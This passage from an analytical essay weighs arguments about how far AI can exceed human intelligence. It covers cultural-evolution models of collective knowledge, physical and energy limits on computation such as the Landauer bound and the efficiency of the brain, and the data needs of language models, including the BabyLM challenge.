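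How much this matters depends on what share of their time researchers spend waiting. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers do not, and guesses that progress might speed up 50 times. That would be right if researchers now spent about 2% of their time waiting for computers. In a field where they spend half their time waiting for cells to grow, infinitely fast thought could at most double the pace. The delay limits progress equally for a large community and a single mind.

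Kelly also suggests that intelligence may have a maximum and that people may already have reached it, since other physical quantities, such as temperature, are finite. But even if there is a maximum, people could be far below it, just as a warm room is far below the highest temperature that physics allows.

### How groups gain and lose skills

The best evidence for the community view comes from research on cultural evolution, which studies how knowledge and customs change as people learn from one another. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) liken a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. They argue that inventions come from luck, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and seldom from a lone genius. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan sold theirs. Charles Darwin and Alfred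 Russel Wallace discovered natural selection separately, but both had read Thomas Malthus and travelled among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that such cases are examples and not a systematic count.

Henrich had earlier built a mathematical model of how a society can lose skills. In each generation, N learners copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount α. Results also vary, with a spread β, so a few lucky or inventive learners do better than the teacher. For the bell-like curve that Henrich chose, the skill of the best learner changes each generation by an average of

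β(ln N + 0.577) − α

If α is five times β, a group of 20 loses about 1.4β of skill per generation, a group of 83 breaks even, and a group of 100 gains about 0.2β. Because the change depends on the logarithm of N, making the group ten times larger always adds 2.3β. If α grows as the skill gets harder, progress stops at the level where errors cancel gains.

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) traces the inspiration to prehistoric Tasmania, whose people apparently lost bone tools and warm clothing after the island separated from the Australian mainland some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago.

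Derex had tested the idea in a laboratory in 2013. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes how his team put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds. Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools, less likely to make them worse, and more likely to keep making several types. Four other experiments also support an effect of group size.

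In an experiment with paper aeroplanes, participants learned from one, two or four earlier participants, and the planes flew further over time only when there was a single teacher. Derex and Mesoudi object that participants had to spend 90 seconds with each teacher, whereas learners in Henrich's model choose the best teacher.

Evidence from real societies is more mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food and other resources predicts tool complexity better than population density does. It also cites a review in which more than two thirds of the tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis.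 Read and Andersson, in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019), also favour risk as the explanation, and argue that Henrich's model works only if some people have implausibly high skill. Derex and Mesoudi reply that neighbouring groups exchange ideas, so counting one group's members can miss most of the people who share its knowledge.

How people are in contact matters as well as how many there are. *Collective minds* describes an experiment in which groups of six looked for useful chemical compounds in a virtual laboratory. Groups that split into three pairs and swapped members twice got further than groups that worked together throughout. Constant contact makes people converge on the same ideas, which leaves fewer ideas to combine.

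The evidence that individuals depend on inherited knowledge is strong, but the evidence that population size determines how much a society knows is mixed. Neither implies a limit on what a community can achieve. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that too much connection could eventually reduce variety, but that human society is "still on the positive slope".

### Models as libraries and markets

Language models learn from the written part of this inheritance. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a model is closer to print or a library, which lets people use what others have learned, than to a mind in the making. It also resembles a market. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy, and a model likewise compresses an enormous body of text and loses detail. Someone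 who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) repeats the argument and calls it a category error to see large models as agents in the making.

This account explains where a model's knowledge comes from. It also predicts that a model, as a summary of past writing, should be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about new ones. But Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle seek out truth for itself, because human brains do, though in March 2025 they judged existing systems very far from doing so.

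Their description, in which large models "simply sample and generate text and images", fits a chatbot better than a coding agent. Unlike a library, which never tests the claims in its books, an agent like the one Hausfather used can run a program it has written. Any error message is then new information about the world that no earlier author supplied.

### Societies of agents

James Evans, one of the four who likened models to libraries and markets, has since argued that communities of AI agents could take intelligence much further. His essay with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), also published in *Science*, starts from the same premise as Chollet's and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Earlier leaps in intelligence, they say, came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept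 grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the system as a whole was in effect more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same.

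Their main evidence comes from the reasoning of single models. Evans and other researchers studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that it often reads like a debate among several people who question and correct one another. Encouraging more of this debate improved accuracy on hard problems, and models rewarded only for correct answers also developed more of it. The finding supports the idea that good reasoning has a social form, but it weakens the claim that such reasoning needs a society, because a single model produced the whole debate.

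Evans and colleagues have much less evidence about societies of separate agents. They mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of one. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook a uniquely messy source. Evans and colleagues do not report how much a larger society of agents achieves for the resources it uses, and they say that researchers have barely begun to apply a century of work on human teams to AI reasoning.

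The network scientist Petter Holme, an admirer of Evans's work, published a short criticism, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme writes that groups also make people collectively stupid, and that the diminishing returns to scientific research suggest collective intelligence does not scale well. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed collective stupidity for long enough to produce today's knowledge, and that the two may now cancel out. If so, neither people nor agents trained on human knowledge would get much further.

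Holme offers this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out, but the two forces would balance now only by coincidence. Diminishing returns mean that each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but they can still add something. Holme's stronger objection is that developers may soon build AI that does not resemble human society at all, so analogies with human society are a poor guide to what it will do. This objection applies equally to Evans and colleagues, who infer gains from the analogy, and to Chollet, who infers a limit.

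### From people to machines

Even if human intelligence is collective, people need communities partly because of their individual limits, not all of which apply to machines. Each person lives for a few decades, starts with almost no knowledge, and can share what they learn only slowly, through speech, writing and demonstration.

Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 1.2 billion words in 40 years. The small Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is about 150 billion words, or 125 times as much. A model does not retain everything in its training text, but it can connect findings from more fields than one person has time to follow.

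Copying matters even more, because in Henrich's model a society needs many people just to offset the errors they make in learning from one another. Software can copy a skill exactly, which reduces α to zero, so even a tiny group loses nothing. If one agent writes a useful program, every other agent can have it within seconds. Sharing what agents learn through further training is harder, because two copies that have changed their parameters in different ways cannot simply add the changes together, but they can still exchange notes, data and programs.

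The same research also suggests a weakness of machine communities. A society improves because its members differ, but identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. A vote among 101 weak chess players works because their errors are partly independent, whereas 101 copies of one player could all choose the same bad move. A million copies of a model may therefore be a poor research community unless their developers give them different training, information or roles, and experiments are needed to find out how different the copies can become.

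Human scientists work with inherited knowledge just as AI models do, so a fair comparison also has to give the group of agents and the group of people the same literature and instruments. Even if AI gets its intelligence from people, a society loses no knowledge when a model trains on its books, whereas a conserved quantity can increase in one place only by decreasing in another.

### Three kinds of dependence

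"AI depends on human culture" can mean at least three things, and different observations would refute each.

The weakest claim is that AI depends on past human culture, which is true of every current language model. A system would refute it as a general rule if it became competent at something as broad as physics from its own observations, without ever receiving human text, images or ratings. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but only in Go, and people gave it the rules. The claim does not imply an upper limit on AI, since Isaac Newton also depended on past culture and went beyond it.

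A stronger claim is that AI will always need new human input. Researchers could test it by cutting a group of AI systems off from new human writing, ratings and advice, while leaving them electricity, computers and laboratory equipment. The claim would be false if the systems went on solving increasingly hard problems for years, as judged by outsiders who gave them no feedback, and it would gain support if they soon stopped improving. It already looks doubtful in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as Go and formal proofs. In medicine, somebody has to examine patients and run trials, although robots could eventually do some of that work. People might also go on choosing which problems matter, but that would not mean they supplied the skill to solve them.

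The strongest claim is that AI cannot exceed the collective. If the collective includes the AI, no observation could refute this, because anything the AI discovered would count as the collective's discovery. The claim can be tested if the collective means a human community working without AI. It then fails in any field where an AI system does what such a community has long tried and failed to do, as has happened in Go and, in 2026, on some open problems in mathematics. Showing that AI exceeds human communities in general would take similar results in many fields, including those where experiments are slow.

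Chollet's claim is narrower and concerns the design of AI. A group of AI systems could refute it by producing better successors without human researchers, and faster than a human laboratory with the same computers. It would matter little for this test whether the group worked as one agent or a hundred, which Yudkowsky also says of the wider debate.

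## The view that physical limits leave large room above human performance

AI systems that designed their own successors would eventually reach physical limits, but those limits may lie far above human ability. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, estimates how far. It leaves out regulation, diminishing returns and anything else that could stop progress sooner. The estimate is in effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as extra computation, so software that gets the same result from half the operations counts as much as twice the chips.

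### Software, chips and electricity

For software, Forethought uses a figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning. In March 2025, before GPT-6 existed, it projected that GPT-6's training run would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a model needs 10²⁹ FLOP to learn what a person learns with 10²⁴, software could become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient.

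Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, an estimate taken from Davidson and Houlden. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution also had to find the brain's design by blind search and build it out of living cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

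The calculation for chips rests on the Landauer limit:

1. At room temperature, one joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures.
2. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
4. Forethought puts the chips of March 2025 at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That leaves a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which the note rounds down to 6.

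Epoch AI estimates that the present kind of chip can still improve 200-fold, which covers only about 2 of those orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could in principle exceed the ceiling.

The last step is to build more chips and power them. Forethought estimates that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could raise its share about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases could give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's entire output would add 9 more orders of magnitude.

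Better software alone would raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips would bring the total to 18, and more chips would bring it to 23 with energy collected on Earth or 32 with all the sun's energy.

### The same estimate with newer figures

The projection for GPT-6 was far too high. OpenAI trained the actual model on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to Greg Brockman. If each chip averaged 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 100 days, the run used about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the projection. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier models at around 10²⁶ FLOP. On these figures, software falls short of human lifetime learning by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the midpoint of Forethought's range falls from 12 to 9 or 10.

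The estimate of AI's share of electricity affects the result less. The world uses about 3.5 million megawatts on average, so Forethought's range of 0.1% to 0.3% is 3,500 to 10,500 megawatts. The New Carlisle data centre can draw about 1,240 megawatts with cooling, and nine sites of that size would exceed the top of that range. If AI's share has since grown to 1%, it could rise only 10 to 30 times before reaching Forethought's maximum, and chip production would have room to grow by 4.5 to 5 orders of magnitude.

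The estimate for chips could be too low or too high. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and newer chips approach 10¹³, largely by using 4-bit numbers. If each FLOP requires 10 erasures, the H100 is 7.3 orders of magnitude below the physical limit. But 10 is optimistic for an ordinary circuit, which loses information at every gate. The schoolbook way to multiply two 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND gates and about 56 small adders, and with random inputs each loses roughly 1.2 bits, for a total of about 140 erasures. A chip could get down to 10 only by doing the intermediate steps reversibly. At 140 erasures per FLOP, the limit is 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, which is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ that newer chips approach.

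| Orders of magnitude available | Forethought, March 2025 | With newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 9 to 10 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 5.4 to 7.3 |
| Chip production with energy from Earth | 5 | 4.5 to 5 |
| Total | 23 | about 19 to 22 |

Most of the drop comes from a new starting point. GPT-6 needed less computation than Forethought expected, so software has already made part of the possible gain. The gap between the brain and the most efficient possible learner is unchanged, at Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. This is the least certain number in the estimate, because nobody has built a learner that much more efficient than a person. A factor of 10²⁰ in effective compute also does not mean a factor of 10²⁰ in ability.

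### How much computation a brain needs

The room above human performance depends partly on how close the brain already is to its physical limits. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Comparing this with the brain requires an estimate of the brain's computing rate. For Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. The method Carlsmith trusts most is to count events in the brain and estimate how much arithmetic it takes to imitate each one. About 10¹⁴ spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, cross synapses every second. The method must also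 account for computing when each neuron fires. For the whole brain, this takes about 10¹³ FLOP per second with a very simple model and about 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks the equations include more detail than the tasks require.

Learning adds less computation than one might expect. Researchers who likened it to the usual AI training methods thought it would roughly double the total. Slow changes such as growing new connections are too rare to matter much. In one study of adult mice, 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that receive signals disappeared and formed again over two weeks.

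Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These are estimates of what would suffice, and a more efficient program might need less. They also assume enough memory and fast enough connections, which real computers often lack.

If the brain's work requires 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, its 20 watts supply enough energy for 7 million bit erasures per FLOP at the physical minimum. If a FLOP needs only 10 erasures, the brain uses about 700,000 times the minimum energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is similar, at half a million. At Carlsmith's higher figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the factor is 7,000. The brain would be at the limit only if its work required nearly 10²¹ FLOP per second.

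The same figure shrinks the brain's efficiency advantage over machines. A brain doing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 36 times as many as an H100 and 600 times as many as the Frontier supercomputer. With the NIST figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second, the brain would be 600,000 times as efficient as Frontier. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the H100 is more efficient than the brain.

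### Cannell's case that the brain is efficient

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, thinks a factor of 700,000 is an illusion, because useful computers cannot work with minimum-energy erasures. His first reason is reliability. A stored bit sits behind an energy barrier of height E, like the ridge between Landauer's two valleys, and heat carries it across with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). The bit flips about 2% of the time with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), but only about once in 10¹⁷ tries with a barrier of 1 electronvolt. If the machine loses the barrier's whole energy every time it switches, switching a reliable bit takes about 56 times the Landauer minimum.

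Cannell treats a wire as a row of devices about a nanometre long, each of which must hold the signal and use the same energy. This model predicts that sending a reliable bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules), close to what engineers measure in chips. By his figures, the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, which carries an average of 10 bits per second and needs about 1 watt.

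Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell compares a synapse to an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. Because the particles cross at random, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many. Eight bits take about 100,000 particles, which matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a synapse transmits a signal. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

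Signalling and synapses together therefore need up to 2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10. That leaves room to improve energy efficiency by about one order of magnitude, or by a few if the whole brain could shrink and use shorter wires. But a brain a tenth as wide would release the same heat from a hundredth of the surface, and Cannell calculates that it would reach about 1,180 kelvin without active cooling.

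### The reply

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that thermodynamics requires none of these energy losses. A high barrier keeps a bit safe, but a machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, just as it can recover the energy of the push in Landauer's example. Only kT ln 2 must become heat, however reliable the bit is.

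A machine also doesn't have to use large numbers of particles to multiply. On DaemonicSigil's reading, Cannell's 8-bit analogue multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, while the minimum energy for a digital one is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down at the end can recover the launch energy.

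In the comments, Cannell replied that every conventional computer, like every brain, loses the whole energy of the bit, and that nobody knows whether reversible machines will ever be practical at room temperature. He accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". In his follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he grants that a fully reversible computer could probably be a million times as energy-efficient as the brain, but expects it to be much larger, slower or more error-prone, or to need exotic materials.

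The two sides agree on almost all of the physics but disagree about which machines to include. The table shows how much that choice changes the minimum power needed for 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each row compares that minimum with the brain's 20 watts.

| Assumption | Least power | Brain's power relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minimal erasures per operation | 0.00003 W | 700,000 times |
| 140 minimal erasures, as in an ordinary multiplier | 0.0004 W | 48,000 times |
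| 10 erasures at 1 electronvolt each | 0.0016 W | 12,500 times |
| 140 erasures at 1 electronvolt each | 0.022 W | 900 times |
| Analogue synapses with 5-bit precision, plus 0.1 W for wiring | 0.12 W | 170 times |
| Analogue synapses with 8-bit precision, plus 1 W for wiring | 2 W | 10 times |

Reliability narrows the gap by a factor of 56, and the analogue design and wiring account for most of the rest. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the energy. Cannell chose 8 bits for the more precise synapses but cites measurements averaging around 5, and cutting three bits reduces the energy by a factor of 64. After that, wiring accounts for most of the power, so a design with wires a tenth as long, or one that recovered the energy of its signals, would gain almost as much again.

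Cannell's rows also depend on the assumption that a machine has to imitate synapses. They give the energy needed to copy the brain's components in a certain way, but a different design might solve the same problems without anything like a synapse.

The two camps nearly agree on how much ordinary silicon can still improve. Cannell judged the graphics chips of 2021 to be within 1 or 2 orders of magnitude of their practical limits, and Forethought estimates only 2 orders of improvement for the current kind of chip. The other 4 orders in Forethought's estimate would have to come from machines that nobody knows how to build yet.

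### Where the brain's energy goes

Measurements of brain tissue help explain the gap. In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) report that signalling takes about 70% of the energy used by grey matter, which contains most of the synapses. Passing signals across synapses takes 49%, and spikes take 9%. Most of the rest maintains the voltage of resting cells and keeps them alive. In white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance wiring, signalling takes 18%.

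These shares are uncertain. The first such budget gave 47% to spikes because it relied on the giant axons of squid (an axon is the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes). *Synapses* explains that vertebrate axons leak much less charge during a spike. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly to processing information. They blocked one cellular process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much less oxygen the tissue used. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal scaffolding accounted for 25% and 22%, and making fats for 18%. But *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work in rats and humans that puts all non-signalling use at about a quarter of signalling use.

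A machine might not need to spend energy on this upkeep, but that would save a factor of two at most. Nearly all of the gap comes from signaling. According to Jamadar and colleagues, when an excitatory neuron fires once a second, its synaptic transmission uses about 1.6 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 10,000 connections for a neuron in the brain's cognitive areas, so each spike uses about 160,000 molecules per connection. One molecule supplies roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, enough for 28 minimal erasures, so each signal across a synapse uses enough energy for about 4.5 million erasures. This is close to the 7 million erasures per FLOP calculated from the brain's total power.

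The physicist David Wolpert thinks the brain's wiring must also be very far from the theoretical limits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon.

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separate computation from communication and conclude that the cortex's energy use for computation is optimal once the energy needed for communication is included. At the Landauer limit, even 0.2 watts is enough for 7 × 10¹⁹ bit erasures per second, or 70,000 per operation at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. So the brain can be well designed for an organ made of cells and still use thousands of times more energy than the Landauer limit requires.

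Communication uses more energy than computation in chips too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The addition uses about 200,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase 32 bits. Cannell calculates that moving the weights of a brain-sized network three centimetres across a circuit board, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its weights in the synapses that use them, so it has to move only the neurons' outputs, which are about 10,000 times fewer than the weights. Data centres avoid much of this energy use through batching.

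### The estimate that superintelligence needs impossible power

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan reach the opposite conclusion to Forethought's in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need with what they call the Erasi equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

Here E_brain is the brain's power, which they put at 12 watts. f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of human brains the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and G at 8 billion because people solve problems collectively.

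The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, which simulated brain tissue in great biological detail. A simulation of 10 million mouse neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this up to the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain, multiplied by about 30,000 to correct for the slow speed, and got f = 2.7 × 10¹³. A superintelligence would then need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. To surpass one human brain, it would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times US capacity.

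The paper's own inputs give a smaller f than it reports. Scaling 270 kilowatts up 10,000 times gives 2.7 gigawatts, which is 2.25 × 10⁸ times the brain's 12 watts, while the paper has 9 × 10⁸. With the correction for speed, f should be about 6.5 × 10¹². The factor-of-four error hardly matters here, but the source of the other twelve orders of magnitude is worth examining.

Old hardware explains some of them. The Blue Brain computer performed about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. An H100 performs about 260 times as many, though at lower numerical precision than a scientific simulation may need. The level of detail explains far more. Simulating a whole human brain this way in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second, some 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites a similar spread from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated that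 simulating spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, simulating the cells' electrical behaviour 10²², and including their chemistry 10²⁵.

The next table shows the result recalculated for chips alone, with s still at 3. Including servers and cooling would make the values in the lower rows roughly two and a half times as high.

| Assumptions | Power to surpass one brain | Power to surpass 8 billion brains |
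|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan's published values | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| The same simulation on chips as efficient as an H100 | 9 × 10¹¹ W | 7 × 10²¹ W |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second per brain, same chips | 210,000 W | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, same chips | 2,100 W | 1.7 × 10¹³ W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, chips 200 times as efficient | 11 W | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ W |

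Part of their conclusion still holds. On today's chips, a machine with three times the computing rate of all human brains together would need about five times the world's electricity, even if each brain is assumed to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With chips at the limit that Epoch AI gives for present technology, it would need about 2.5% of the world's electricity.

The choice of G is also hard to defend. Most of what 8 billion brains do, such as seeing and walking, adds nothing to science or technology. In their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan themselves used 8 million brains, assuming that 1% of people spend a tenth of their time planning and coordinating for everyone else. With that number and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, the chips would draw about 17 gigawatts, half a percent of the world's electricity.

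Stiefel and Coggan could object that simplified neurons will never be enough, because they assume that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation and rule out clever programs as shortcuts. But they give no evidence that thinking depends on most of the molecular detail in the simulation, and AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026 using existing data centres. This shows that some of the hardest human work can be done without biological detail. It doesn't refute their claim about a complete mind, because they do not count success in limited fields as equivalent to human intelligence. There is also no agreed value for f, because researchers have not defined a biological equivalent of the FLOP. Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, repeated the Erasi result in 2026 but acknowledged that, without such a definition, nobody may know how efficient the brain is in watts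 per FLOP.

### What kind of limit each one is

A physical limit, such as the Landauer limit for a given number of erasures at a given temperature, applies to every possible machine. Stiefel and Coggan's result is an engineering limit because it depends on present-day chips, and they say that superintelligence is not impossible in principle. The 200-fold limit on silicon and Cannell's 1-electronvolt bit are also engineering limits, which a new kind of device could remove. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* suggests that human axons may already be about as thin as physics allows, but this limit on neurons doesn't necessarily apply to other ways of sending a signal.

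DaemonicSigil proposes superconducting wires as a way to avoid the energy loss that Cannell attributes to wiring. Some materials carry current without resistance at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The minimum heat released by erasing a bit at that temperature is about a quarter of that at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the whole saving pumping the heat out to a warm room. Cooling therefore leaves the physical limit on total energy use unchanged, and the benefit comes from removing the wires' resistance. Whether that benefit justifies cooling a computer is an engineering question.

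Depending on the prices of labor and electricity, a machine can be far less energy-efficient than a brain and still be worth running. Suppose an hour of skilled work costs $50 and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An AI doing the same work in the same time could draw 500 kilowatts, 25,000 times as much as a brain, before its electricity cost more than the worker. If electricity makes up a tenth of the AI's total cost, it could draw 50 kilowatts before its total cost exceeded the worker's.

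For the same reason, an efficient brain would not set an upper limit on machine performance. A machine only as efficient as the brain could still be larger or faster. By Cannell's figures, an artificial brain running 1,000 times as fast would draw about 10 kilowatts and use the same energy per thought as the original. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also doubted that self-improvement has to wait for hardware as efficient as the brain, and expected algorithms as capable as the brain's to come first.

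Cannell argues against a sudden jump, in which an AI becomes orders of magnitude more capable within days by rewriting its own software, but he does not rule out AI going far beyond people. He thinks evolution and AI researchers have already converged on much the same kind of neural network, so a vastly better design is unlikely to turn up suddenly. He does not consider AlphaZero a counterexample, because it surpassed human players only after far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. He concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. His disagreement with Forethought, which expects large software gains, is mainly about how quickly they could arrive.

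Hardware also takes time to accumulate. In 2023 Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day, so an AI that controlled all of them would still need days to train a much larger successor.

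## How much data and computation people and models need to learn

People and language models need very different amounts of data and computation to reach a given level of skill, and the amounts that models need have been falling for years. The requirements therefore depend on the learner and the method rather than being fixed. People compare best with models on sample efficiency, which is how much performance a learner gains from a given amount of data.

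### Words and operations

Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) gives this as the assumption behind the usual "child-sized" data set. At that rate, a child hears 28 to 98 million words by age 14. Current language models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026). A model trained on 5 trillion words would have read 50,000 times as many words as a 14-year-old would have heard at 100 million.

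The gap in computation is smaller. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a billion seconds is about 32 years. So

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

which is Forethought's figure for a human lifetime of learning. Recent frontier models, at 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, use some 100 to 700 times as much. This ratio is shaky. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP and the gap nearly closes, while at 10¹³ it grows to 10,000 or more. The estimate also counts everything the brain does, including balance and dreams.

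The next table shows the two quantities together. The figures are based on two tokens per word, six FLOPs per parameter for each token, and 5 trillion words for the frontier model.

| Learner | Different words | Computation | Computation per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to age 14 | 100 million | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Model with 124 million parameters that reads a child's share of text ten times | 100 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
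| Pythia model with a billion parameters | 150 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| Frontier model | 5 trillion | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP |

On these figures, a child's brain does about 200 times as much computation per word as a frontier model does in training. Most of that computation has nothing to do with words, but people may still need less data partly because they do more computation on each sentence.

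### Models that learn from a child's share of text

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more words than a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth round. Entrants in the Strict track may use up to 100 million words, and those in Strict-Small up to 10 million. A new track divides 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers supply a collection that includes 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 22 million of film subtitles, but entrants may use their own text instead.

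A model may train on its text only about ten times. The organisers introduced this limit after the 2024 round, in which entries that used more computation tended to do better, because this gave well-funded teams an advantage and because children don't hear each sentence hundreds of times. A second model may act as a teacher, but the text it produces counts towards the word limit. The first model may not train on the probabilities the teacher assigns to words, because they would pass on some of what the teacher learned from much more text.

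Many of the tests compare two texts, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep", and the model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the correct one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from modified architectures, new training objectives, carefully prepared text and searches for good training settings. Teams often tried a curriculum, usually presenting easy material before hard, but only one saw a significant improvement.

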